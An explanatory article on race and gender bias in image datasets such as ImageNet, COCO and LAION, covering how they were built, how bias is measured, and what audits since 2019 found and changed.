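# Race and gender bias in computer vision datasets and models, and what dataset audits have changed since 2020

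## How image datasets are built and what counts as bias in them

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images. Its software names the objects in a photograph, finds the faces in a crowd, captions a picture or generates one from a description. Nearly all of it now uses models that learn from datasets of a few thousand to several billion images, most with a label or text attached. A model learns the patterns in its training data, including unwanted ones. If the pictures captioned "doctor" mostly show men, the model learns that pattern too.

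A dataset audit systematically inspects what a dataset contains, who appears in it and how they are labeled. What an audit can find depends a good deal on how the dataset was built. Some makers pay people to check every label, while others use software to pair images with text from web pages, without anyone checking each pair.

### Labels that people confirm

ImageNet, which dates from 2009, is the best-known image collection with hand-checked labels. Its categories come from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups nouns into sets of synonyms, or synsets, each standing for one concept, and arranges them in a hierarchy (a coffee table is a table). *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes three steps in building ImageNet: taking concepts from WordNet, collecting candidate images for each from search engines, and paying workers to remove the wrong ones.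 To get more varied candidates, ImageNet's makers added related words to the queries and translated them into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Only about one in ten images returned by search engines was correct, so the workers did most of the cleaning. They saw one concept at a time, with its definition and a batch of candidate images, and clicked on every image that contained it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how their votes were combined. At least ten workers judged an initial sample for each concept, which showed how much agreement that concept needed. An image might need five votes to be labeled a Burmese cat, but far fewer to be labeled a cat. An independent group later checked the results and found that 99.7% of the labels were correct.

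That figure is weak evidence about pictures of people, because the check covered 80 synsets from the mammal and vehicle branches of the hierarchy and none from the branch for people. The workers' task was also easy. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that they only had to confirm a given label and saw no alternatives. Yang and colleagues add that people tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a thing is in a picture, and that search engines return the most distinctive images of a concept. A search for Bahamians, for example, returns images of people in traditional costume. Workers reasonably confirm the label, and the category ends up with accurately labelled but stereotyped images.

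"ImageNet" can mean the full collection, ImageNet-21K, or a subset, ImageNet-1K, and findings about race and gender bias in one may not apply to the other. ImageNet-21K had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, called synsets, by 2014. ImageNet-1K, which was made for an annual competition and is used in most research, has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images. ImageNet-21K has 2,832 categories of people, which hold roughly 8.3% of its images, while ImageNet-1K has three (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). An offensive category in ImageNet-21K therefore did not necessarily affect a model trained only on ImageNet-1K. People still appear incidentally in ImageNet-1K, in photographs of pets, household objects and sports.

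Training on labels of this kind is called supervised classification. The model takes the pixels of an image as input and outputs one score per category. Training compares these scores with the correct label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct category scores higher. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The finished model can only assign categories from its list, so if the list includes a slur, the model can assign it to any photograph. Training also favours any visual cue that helps predict the label, whether that cue is a stethoscope or the sex of the person wearing it.

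### Captions taken from the web

People cannot check billions of images by hand. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) dropped the fixed list of categories and trained a model on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. OpenAI released the model, CLIP, the same year, and the name now refers to a type of model rather than a single one.

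One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, so that images and texts lie in the same space. CLIP trains on batches of image-text pairs. A batch of *N* pairs gives *N* × *N* combinations of an image and a text, of which only *N* are real pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers it for the other *N*² − *N* combinations. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each batch had more than a billion combinations.

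This procedure does not mark which word belongs to which part of the picture. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) note in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* that web captions describe a whole image rather than the individuals in it, so a model can easily associate words with gender. If most photographs captioned "doctor" show men, any visual feature that distinguishes men helps the model match the picture to the word.

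After training, CLIP can sort images into categories it was not trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each category as a text, typically "A photo of a {label}." The model computes the similarity between the image and each text, then converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to one. In 2021, this method reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet-1K without using any of the dataset's labelled training images. Users can choose any categories, including "criminal", and because the probabilities must add up to one, some label always ranks highest, even when none fits.

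OpenAI built CLIP's training set by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query, and never published it. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most replications use the open collections of LAION, a non-profit research group. Auditors have had to use them too, so much of what they know about "CLIP's data" is actually about LAION's.

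Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected images with alt-text, the text a page provides for when an image cannot be displayed, and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to measure the similarity between each remaining image and its text, and removed English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. The filtering removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion are in English.

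The cut-off is a judgement call. For the earlier and smaller collection, *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) set it at 0.3 after looking at examples. DataComp, a later benchmark for building such datasets, kept the best-scoring 30% of its pool of 12.8 billion pairs. Whatever the cut-off, the scoring model itself learned from web captions, so its associations influence which pairs the next model is trained on. A group's pass rate is the share of its images that such a filter keeps.

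Some filtering is hard to avoid because alt-text is poor source material. It exists for people who use screen readers, but Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) observe in *Who's in and who's out?* that many site owners write it to improve their search rankings. They cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had a filler such as "blank". Bad labels in a web-scraped collection come from whoever wrote the page, whereas those in ImageNet usually come from a dictionary entry or a worker who approved the label too quickly.

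### Two measures of bias

*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definitions of bias for comparing data with models. The definitions, needed for experiments on balancing training data, separate how often a group appears from what appears with it.

Let $s_k$ be 1 when an image shows group $k$ and 0 when it does not, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of images that the group ought to have. The average of $s_k$ over the dataset, written $\mathbb{E}[s_k]$, is the share it does have. Representation bias is the largest gap between the two:

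$$\text{Representation bias} = \max_k \left| \pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k] \right|$$

Now let $y_r$ be 1 when label $r$, say an occupation, goes with the image. Association bias is the largest difference in how often a label occurs inside a group and outside it:

$$\text{Association bias} = \max_{k,r} \left| \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 0] \right|$$

Suppose a dataset has 100 images, each of one person, and "doctor" is its only occupation label. The target is half men and half women, but the dataset has 80 men and 20 women. Men's share is 0.8 instead of 0.5, so representation bias is 0.3. Forty of the 80 men are doctors, compared with 2 of the 20 women, so association bias is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

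If someone rebuilds the set with 50 men and 50 women, drawn at random from more pictures of the same kind, representation bias drops to zero. But half the men (25 of 50) and a tenth of the women (5 of 50) are still doctors, so association bias remains 0.4.

| Invented set of 100 images | Men (of whom doctors) | Women (of whom doctors) | Representation bias | Association bias | Men among the doctors |
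|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 80 (40) | 20 (2) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Equal head counts | 50 (25) | 50 (5) | 0 | 0.4 | 83% |
| Equal rates of doctors | 80 (40) | 20 (10) | 0.3 | 0 | 80% |
| Both equal | 50 (25) | 50 (25) | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In the row with equal rates, association bias is zero, but four in five doctors are men because four in five people overall are men. Girrbach and colleagues measure gender bias in data by the share of women among the images that go with a word, which depends on both association bias and the overall imbalance between men and women. Neither measure is wrong, but figures from studies that measure bias differently can't be compared directly.

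The target is also a choice. If the target were 80% men, the dataset as collected would have no representation bias. Yang and colleagues leave the decision to whoever uses the data. Equal shares might suit someone who wants similar error rates for men and women, while census figures might suit someone who wants the images to match the working population. The formulas also don't identify which associations are harmful, a limit that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge.

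The same definitions apply to a model, with its predicted probabilities replacing the counts. If a model trained on the dataset as collected gives "doctor" an average probability of 0.6 for men and 0.05 for women, its association bias is 0.55, compared with 0.4 in the data, an increase called bias amplification. Bias transfer refers more broadly to how well bias in the data predicts the same bias in the model.

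Two other faults are often called bias, and neither formula detects them. One is the use of offensive labels. A racial slur is wrong as a category name however many images the category contains, even if they are perfectly balanced between men and women. ImageNet's makers removed synsets whose dictionary entries carried warnings such as "derogatory" or "slur", but they missed others, which a later clean-up had to address.

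The other kind of bias is unequal error. Suppose a model classifies photos of 50 men and 50 women, with 15 doctors in each group, and labels 15 men and 15 women as doctors. Its association bias is zero. But if the 15 men are all doctors and only 9 of the 15 women are, the model has missed six female doctors and mislabeled six other women as doctors. Its accuracy is 100% for men and 76% for women, and the lower number is the worst-group accuracy. Measuring unequal error requires a trained model and test images with reliable labels, so a count of the training data can't reveal it.

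### Perceived and self-reported attributes

All of these calculations require the gender and race of the people pictured, but scraped photographs don't come with that information. Most studies therefore use perceived gender or race, a label that an observer or a classifier assigns based on appearance.

Researchers who label people's gender or race from images or captions mostly acknowledge the limits of doing so. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image datasets, relies on labels that count an image as male if at least one caption has the word "man" and none has "woman". Its documentation states that neither gender identity nor sex assigned at birth can be inferred from an image. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), Schumann, Ricco and colleagues had annotators choose between "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown". They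 left out "non-binary" because it describes an identity, which only the person can report. Yang and colleagues recorded skin colour instead of race because they considered it easier to see. *REVISE* also uses skin colour in place of race, but calls it a "poor proxy".

Perceived race is much harder to label reliably than perceived gender. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images that their classifier had already sorted. The classifier and the human annotators never confused men with women, though the classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. On race, the two people agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The classifier agreed with them almost as well (0.638 on average), which suggests that the disagreement comes more from the categories than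 from the classifier. In the full dataset, the classifier marked more than half of all detected people as "unclear". Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, found that face datasets with nominally the same racial categories apply them in substantially different ways.

Dataset builders can ask people for their demographic attributes instead of guessing them from pictures. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting, paid participants from 81 countries and areas, who reported their own pronouns and ancestry. They argue that guessing these attributes can entrench stereotypes and hurt people who are mislabeled. Their dataset is suited to testing models, but it can't replace training data. Even LAION-400M is tens of thousands of times larger, and nobody can go back and ask the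 people in training images how they identify.

Perceived race and gender labels are the right ones for some purposes. A model works only from pixels, so its stereotypes are tied to how people look, which perceived labels can measure. These labels can't show how many people in a dataset identify as women or as Black.

### What each kind of study can establish

Evidence on bias comes from several kinds of study that are easy to confuse. In the table, a datasheet is a structured document describing how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it is for.

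| Kind of study | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset audit | What a collection contains, who appears in it and under which labels | How a model trained on it will behave |
| Test of a trained model | How that model treats groups, on the images and categories chosen | Where the behaviour comes from |
| Statistical link between data and model | How closely bias in the data tracks bias in the model, concept by concept | That the data cause it |
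| Retraining experiment | What changes in a model when only the data change | That the effect holds for other data or much larger models |
| Filter study | Which groups have lower pass rates | What their absence does to a later model |
| Survey of documentation | Whether datasheets exist and which parts makers fill in | Whether anyone acts on them |
| Follow-up of an audit | What makers, users and lawmakers did afterwards | That they would not have done it anyway |

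## What inspections of ImageNet and other hand-labelled datasets found

In September 2019, the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay about ImageNet-21K's categories of people, which had been online for a decade with little public attention. They counted 2,833 categories (ImageNet's makers count 2,832) and looked at the pictures in them. Many categories are jobs or hobbies, such as "hairdresser" or "cheerleader", and some are races or nationalities. Others are judgements, such as "bad person", "drug addict" and "kleptomaniac", and some are racist or misogynistic slurs. The pictures include people's selfies and holiday photos. A picture of a child in sunglasses is labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane is labelled "snob".

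ImageNet took labels like these from WordNet, a dictionary that has to include words such as "loser" even though an image collection doesn't need them as categories.

Crawford and Paglen trained a model on only the person categories, excluding proper nouns, to show what such labels do to a model. They put it online as ImageNet Roulette. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a face detector located any faces and the model chose a category for each. The site then returned the photograph with each face boxed and labelled with its category. If the detector found no face, the model classified the whole scene.

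The site went viral. Ruiz reported in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (2019) that white users tended to get wrong but harmless labels (an editor at the Verge was labelled a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant"), while users of colour reported racist slurs. One user wrote that every picture they uploaded was labelled with a word for Black people, sometimes an archaic one, although the available labels also included "doctor" and "parent". A likely reason is that white people appear throughout the job and hobby categories, so white skin does little to distinguish between them, whereas dark skin is rare outside a few categories and is therefore a strong cue for those.

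Crawford and Paglen called the site a provocation and took it down after 27 September 2019. The site is good evidence that a model will use whatever categories its makers give it, but weak evidence about computer vision in general use, because most models trained on ImageNet use ImageNet-1K, which leaves out nearly all of these categories. The reports of slurs came from users who chose to post their results, so nobody knows how often the model produced slurs.

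### Offensive category names

Yang and colleagues, a team that included ImageNet creators Jia Deng and Fei-Fei Li, had been working on the problem since September 2018. They disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and published their first results two days before Crawford and Paglen's essay.

The researchers first had twelve graduate students from their department, who came from four countries, read the name and dictionary definition of each of the 2,832 categories and mark it as offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive names included slurs and profanity. Sensitive names were those that could offend if misapplied, including any that classified people by ethnicity, religion, politics or sexual orientation. The students were told to mark a name as unsafe if they could think of any reason not to include it. They did not have to consider whether a picture could show the concept.

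Yang and colleagues marked 1,593 names as unsafe, of which, according to Ruiz, 438 were offensive and 1,155 sensitive. The total therefore overstates the number of slurs, since nearly three quarters of the unsafe names are words like "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "separatist", which are fine in a dictionary but questionable as labels for software to give strangers. Yang and colleagues also warn that "safe" means only that a name is inoffensive, not that anyone can or should infer it from a photograph.

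| Stage of the clean-up | People categories left | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing unsafe names (1,593 categories, 600,040 images) | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After removing names that are hard to picture (1,081 categories, 443,547 images) | 158 | 133,697 |

Other datasets took their categories from the same dictionary, WordNet. In *Large Datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane examined 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million 32-by-32-pixel pictures made by researchers at MIT and New York University. The researchers searched the web for more than 53,000 WordNet nouns, collected the results automatically, and used each search term as the label, so the pictures weren't labelled by hand as ImageNet's were.

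Prabhu and Birhane found that the search terms used for 80 Million Tiny Images had included slurs. Gizmodo Australia reported more than 1,750 images labelled with the n-word, while VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000. According to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*, nine derogatory terms were each applied to more than a thousand images. That makes at least 9,000 images, or roughly one in 9,000. Despite this small share, a classifier trained on all the labels could output any of those terms. The makers withdrew the dataset after the audit.

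Prabhu and Birhane also found at least 315 of the 1,593 unsafe ImageNet categories in Tencent ML-Images, a dataset of 18 million pictures. The shared categories included "bad person" and "mamma's boy."

### Concepts that a picture cannot show

Some names are inoffensive but still make bad image labels, because a photograph can't show, for example, that someone is a philanthropist. Yang and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers rate the 1,239 safe names for imageability, meaning how easily a word calls up a mental picture, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy).

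The researchers used twenty names with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "agnostic", to catch careless workers. They discarded all ratings from anyone whose root-mean-square error on these names was two points or more. They kept collecting ratings for each name until three new ones in a row fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. This took an average of 8.8 ratings per name.

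The median score was 2.60. After looking through the results, Yang and colleagues set the cut-off at 4, which only 158 names reached. They kept "rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) and dropped "bookworm" (3.77) and "hobbyist" (1.20).

Yang and colleagues then tested how these imageability ratings relate to what a model can learn. Models might do better on imageable categories because the images have something visible in common. They might also find abstract categories easy because search engines illustrate them with stereotyped pictures, which would make these categories more dangerous. The team trained a ResNet34, a standard image classifier, on 143 safe categories with at least 1,000 images each, using 700 images per category for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing.

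The classifier was right 63.8% of the time on imageable categories and 53.0% on the rest. The correlation between a category's imageability and the classifier's accuracy was 0.23. This supports the first possibility only weakly, because imageability accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy (0.23 squared).

Individual categories show why imageability and classifier accuracy are only loosely linked. "Conversational partner" scored 1.8 for imageability, and the classifier got only 20.5% of its pictures right, as expected. "Bridegroom" scored the maximum 5.0 but reached only 40%, mainly because ImageNet has a second "bridegroom" category with a slightly different definition. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored 2.5 but reached 89%, because search engines had returned pictures of old artefacts, workers had approved them, and the classifier learned to recognise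 artefacts. The same thing could happen with a category whose pictures mostly share a skin colour or a style of dress, and high accuracy would hide the problem.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in the imageability score, which is that it measures how easily people imagine a thing rather than how easily they could recognise it. "Daughter" scored 5.0, although nothing in a photograph of a woman, beyond her being female, shows that she is a daughter. Unfamiliar words also scored low. "Cotter", which means a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

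### What the clean-up left behind

The cleaned ImageNet-21K came out in 2021 with 158 categories of people remaining, though few model builders switched to it. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, inspected it and found that it still contained 25,593 images from 1,424 of the old labels under other names.

An image in ImageNet-21K could belong to several categories, so deleting one category left any copy in another untouched. Some of the remaining copies are harmless, such as pictures deleted from "songstress" that remain under "singer". Others arguably have a worse label than the one removed, such as pictures from "cover girl" that remain under "G-string" and pictures from "lover" that remain under "bosom". The remaining copies equal about 2.5% of the 1,043,587 images that the clean-up removed. Matching image files across categories would have caught exact copies.

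Luccioni and Crawford also object to categories that passed both tests. "Model" consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" includes people photographed without their knowledge on trains and in parks. "Stranger" and "friend" describe a relationship with someone outside the picture. The students' ratings could not have caught the first two problems, because the students judged names and never saw the images. (Luccioni and Crawford describe them as judging images, but the published instructions ask only about words.)

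Luccioni and Crawford's most quoted example on race is ImageNet's "rapper" category, which they say contains only images of Black men. Yang and colleagues had earlier sampled 100 images from the category, and their workers labelled 66.4% as showing dark skin. Both findings may be right, because the workers could also choose "medium" and skin colour is only a proxy for race. But Luccioni and Crawford give no count and don't say how they decided who was Black. It is safer to conclude that Black men are heavily over-represented in the category.

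### Who appears in the images

The 66.4% comes from the third stage of Yang and colleagues' work, a count of the people in the remaining categories. Of the attributes that US anti-discrimination law protects, they judged that only gender, skin colour and age could be seen in a picture. They drew 100 random images from each of the 139 categories with at least 100 images. Crowdworkers picked out the people in each image who fitted the category and recorded their perceived gender (male, female or unsure), skin colour (light, medium or dark) and age group. At least two workers had to agree on a label, and the count took 109,545 judgements.

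Women were under-represented overall, although some categories were mostly female. The average share of dark skin across categories was 6.2%. The categories well above that average, such as rappers and basketball players (34.5%), largely fit stereotypes. "First lady" reached 51.9% because most of its pictures show Michelle Obama.

Yang and colleagues had decided against using software to find the people, because a detector that misses some groups would distort the count. Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, had accepted that risk to cover far more images. They ran a face detector over all 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1K and 1.18 million images from the person categories, then used a second set of models to estimate each face's age and gender. Women made up 41.62% of the faces in ImageNet-1K and 31.11% in the person categories. People over 60 made up only 1.71% of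 the faces in ImageNet-1K.

The models used to measure the bias are themselves biased. Dulhanty and Wong tested their gender model on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits balanced by gender and skin type. It classified every man correctly but only 83.57% of women, and 69% of women with darker skin. A model that misclassifies only women will undercount them.

If the model made the same errors on ImageNet-1K as on the benchmark, the true share of women would be about 50% (41.62 ÷ 0.8357), and the imbalance would disappear. Dulhanty and Wong also report error rates on a second test set, where the model misjudged some men too, and those rates give about 44%. For the person categories, these two rough corrections give 37% and 31%, so women are clearly in the minority there under either one.

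Prabhu and Birhane repeated the census of ImageNet-1K with another face-analysis system, InsightFace, and compared the results with those from DEX, the type of model that Dulhanty and Wong had used. The two systems found between 101,070 and 132,201 people. InsightFace identified 83,436 images containing people, and classified 73,746 people as men and 26,840 as women, with average ages of about 33 and 26. Women were therefore 27% of the total, compared with 42% in Dulhanty and Wong's census of nearly the same images. Across the 1,000 categories, the two systems' counts of people correlated strongly (0.97), but their estimates of gender skew (0.72) and age (0.57) correlated less well. Automatic censuses of this period can thus show where people appear and roughly which categories lean male or female, but their overall percentages are not reliable.

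Many of the categories with lopsided gender ratios have nothing to do with people. Dulhanty and Wong found that over 92% of the faces in pictures of barracouta and tench, both fish, appeared male, presumably because anglers like to pose with a catch, while 88% of the faces in pictures of golden retrievers appeared female. Prabhu and Birhane found more women with harps, cellos and flutes, and more men with drums, trombones and saxophones, which matches Western stereotypes. A model could learn to use the person in a picture as a clue to the fish or the instrument.

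Gender also affects how people appear in the dataset. Prabhu and Birhane used software to score images for nudity and found the highest average scores in five categories of clothing, including bikinis and miniskirts, where most of the people were young women. Five volunteers reviewed a shortlist of about 7,000 images and all agreed that 61 were pornographic or voyeuristic, or showed exposed genitals (the main text of the paper says 62). The true number could be higher, since nobody checked the other 1.2 million images by hand.

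A similar imbalance exists in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with five human-written captions per image. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky had crowdworkers label 28,315 people in 15,762 of its images. Three workers judged each person's gender and placed their skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They labelled 47.4% of the people male and 23.7% female, and most of the rest were too unclear to label. They rated 61.0% as lighter-skinned (1 to 3) and 8.1% as darker-skinned (4 to 6). Only 226 images, or 1.4%, had a darker-skinned woman as their main subject, too few to test reliably how a model treats this group.

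### Whether identity can be read from a picture

All of these counts depend on someone looking at a stranger and recording a gender or a skin colour. Crawford and Paglen object to that practice as well as to the slurs. They argue that training sets are built on the assumption that the members of each concept share a visible essence, so that a debtor or a kleptomaniac looks different from other people. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. Birhane made the same comparison in a statement published by Lero, an Irish software research centre.

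Crawford and Paglen extend the argument to gender and race. UTKFace, a dataset of over 20,000 faces, gives each person one of two genders and one of five races. They point out that apartheid South Africa also sorted people into a few races, partly by appearance, and that officials reclassified many people, some of them several times. Better balance doesn't answer the objection, in their view. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset after critics showed that its software often failed on darker-skinned faces, and it did so by taking nearly a million photographs from Flickr and measuring features such as skull shape. Luccioni and Crawford call the assignment of identities from images "automated essentialism" and consider it wrong even when the label happens to be right, because the people pictured never agreed to it. (ImageNet's makers have since released a version of ImageNet-1K with blurred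 faces.)

Yang and colleagues reply that studying how an imbalance affects models requires good labels for who is in the images. Most technical methods for making a model fairer need such labels too. Even the critics Luccioni and Crawford had to judge from the pictures who was Black and who was a man before they could report that the "rapper" images show Black men.

The objection holds for most of the categories it was first raised against. A picture doesn't show whether someone is a snob or a debtor, and there is no good reason to train a model to guess. The objection is weaker against counts of perceived gender or skin colour, which are meant only to reflect how observers would describe the people pictured. Researchers can test whether observers agree. Because 77% of their workers were white and 63% were male, Zhao and colleagues checked whether workers from different racial groups disagreed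 about skin colour more than workers from the same group. The average difference between two workers was about the same either way, at 0.86 steps on the six-step scale for different groups and 0.87 for the same group. The labels are imprecise, but the workers' own race does not seem to have shifted them much.

Avoiding direct labels can also make the data worse. Earlier studies of COCO inferred gender from the captions. Zhao and colleagues compared 5,413 of these inferred labels with labels from their own workers. The two sets agreed on 66.3% of the images and contradicted each other on only 1.4%. But the remaining 32.3% could not reliably be given a single gender, for example because the person was too small or the image showed both men and women.

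Publishing labels can still harm the people in the pictures, who may find themselves mislabelled in a public file. Yang and colleagues decided not to publish theirs for this reason. They instead proposed a web tool that would rebalance a category on request by removing images of the over-represented group, and estimated that it could do so for gender in 131 categories and for skin colour in 117. The tool would also withhold a random tenth of the smaller group's images, so that users could not work out the label of a missing picture. Withholding the labels protects the people pictured, but Yang and colleagues admit that it also prevents outsiders from measuring whether a model makes more errors on one group than another. Zhao and colleagues did make their labels available for research.

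### What people write about different groups

Captions add a kind of bias that category labels don't, because the writer chooses what to mention. Zhao and colleagues searched COCO's training captions for racial terms. They estimate that writers mentioned race for 0.54% of the people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race. Writers apparently treated white as the default. The estimated rates assume that the training images have the same racial mix as the validation images, because only the validation images had skin colour labels.

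They also found 1,691 instances of profane language, in 0.40% of the captions. These included racist, sexist and homophobic slurs. Paid workers wrote the captions, so human labelling does not guarantee that a dataset is free of slurs.

Captions of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people might differ simply because the scenes differ. In COCO, lighter-skinned people appear more often indoors, near sinks and potted plants, and darker-skinned people more often outdoors. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues masked out the people and paired each image of a darker-skinned person with the most similar image of a lighter-skinned person. They kept the closest 40% of pairs, a total of 876 images, and trained classifiers to predict the person's skin-tone group from the caption alone. They scored the classifiers by AUC, on which random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%.

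A classifier that used the overall meaning of the captions reached 68.9%, though some of that could come from racial terms, which the researchers had left in. A second classifier, which used only the 100 most common words and excluded racial terms, still reached 61.8%. Captions of lighter-skinned people were also slightly more positive in tone (0.073 compared with 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1), but the difference is too small for most readers to notice.

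The matching is the weak point of this experiment. To check it, the researchers trained a classifier on the masked images, and it could not tell the two groups apart. But a similar classifier had barely beaten chance (55.4%) even before the matching, so the check would have missed subtle differences in the scenes. The result is reasonable evidence that people choose different words for different groups, but poor evidence of how large the effect is.

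Zhao and colleagues also tested six captioning models trained on COCO, all now long out of date. Five produced no racial terms. The sixth, Transformer, used racial or cultural terms in 14 captions, and in 10 of those cases the human captions had none. For instance, it described one street scene as having "a mexican restaurant" when that description did not apply. Four of the six models wrote captions that matched the human ones slightly better for images of lighter-skinned people, but a measure of whether the captions named the right objects and attributes showed no gap.

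The paper's results give little support to its conclusion that bias was increasing as captioning models improved. When a classifier guessed skin colour from the models' choice of common words, its scores ranged from 62.8% to 65.9% for the three older models and from 64.4% to 68.0% for the three newer ones, with margins of error that mostly overlap. Scores based on the overall meaning of the captions were no higher than 56.3% for any model, well below the 68.9% for captions written by people.

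## What inspections of web-scraped image-text datasets found

Yang and colleagues had twelve students read the name of every people category in ImageNet. LAION-400M has no categories, only about 414 million images, each with the text attached to it on a web page. Because nobody can read that many captions, auditors have searched the dataset for particular words, scored random samples of it, or used software to label every person pictured.

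Auditors have difficulty getting the images because the datasets don't contain them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of DataComp's pool of 12.8 billion pairs, explains that dataset makers usually release a table of web addresses and captions, and users must download the images from the original sites. Over time, the links stop working. Girrbach and colleagues could download 90.7% of LAION-400M in September 2022. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) tried about a million links and got images from only 46% of them. Auditors working a few years apart therefore see different versions of a dataset, and the missing images may differ from the rest.

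### Searching for words

LAION-400M came with a search page that used CLIP to find the images closest to whatever a user typed. Users soon complained that harmless words brought up pornography. In September 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe tested the page for their paper *Multimodal datasets* (2021) with words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "Latina". They got images from pornographic websites, including images of rape. Searches for "big" and "small" also returned pornography.

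These results prove that the dataset contained such images, but they give little indication of how many. The page ranked images by CLIP's associations, so a screen full of pornography for "aunty" might reflect CLIP more than the captions. The researchers recognised this and collected every caption containing "desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "nun" or "Latina", then checked whether the caption or the web address also contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex" and "hot".

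| Word in the caption | Captions found | Also with one of the seven terms | Of those, marked NSFW by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 |

The last column uses LAION's own tag for each image, which estimated whether the image was NSFW ("not safe for work", usually meaning sexual). LAION estimated that less than 1% of the images in the whole dataset were NSFW. Birhane and colleagues conclude from the low numbers in this column that the tag was unreliable.

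That may be right, but an overly broad word check would produce the same pattern. "Adult" is also a clothing size, and a simple text search finds "hot" inside "photo" and "hotel", a particular problem in web addresses, where words run together. There is also no comparison word, such as "monk" or "Latino", to show how often the seven terms turn up anyway. The true number of pornographic images captioned "Latina" is probably between 918 and 10,658. Even 918 is a lot of examples for a model to learn from, but the percentages are too rough to compare groups.

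The researchers also found many inoffensive images with offensive captions, which a filter that looks only at images would miss.

### Scoring a sample of captions

Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether a larger dataset contains proportionally more hateful text. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. An open-source text classifier called pysentimiento, trained to detect misogyny and racism, gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1. The scores estimate whether the text is hateful, whether it targets a specific person or group, and whether it is aggressive. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above some threshold $t$:

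$$\text{Hate Content Rate}(t) = 100 \times \frac{\text{captions scoring above } t}{\text{captions sampled}}$$

With a threshold of 0.5 on any of the three scores, the rate was 0.298% of captions for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, an increase of 15%. The paper reports a more cautious 12%, which compares the top of the 95% confidence interval for the smaller dataset (0.304%) with the bottom of the interval for the larger one (0.341%). LAION-2B-en has 2.3 billion pairs, so its rate amounts to about eight million captions.

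With samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is much less clear whether dataset size caused it, because LAION had also lowered its CLIP cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and suggest that the larger dataset may also have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. Separating these causes would require comparing several datasets of different sizes built the same way, rather than just these two.

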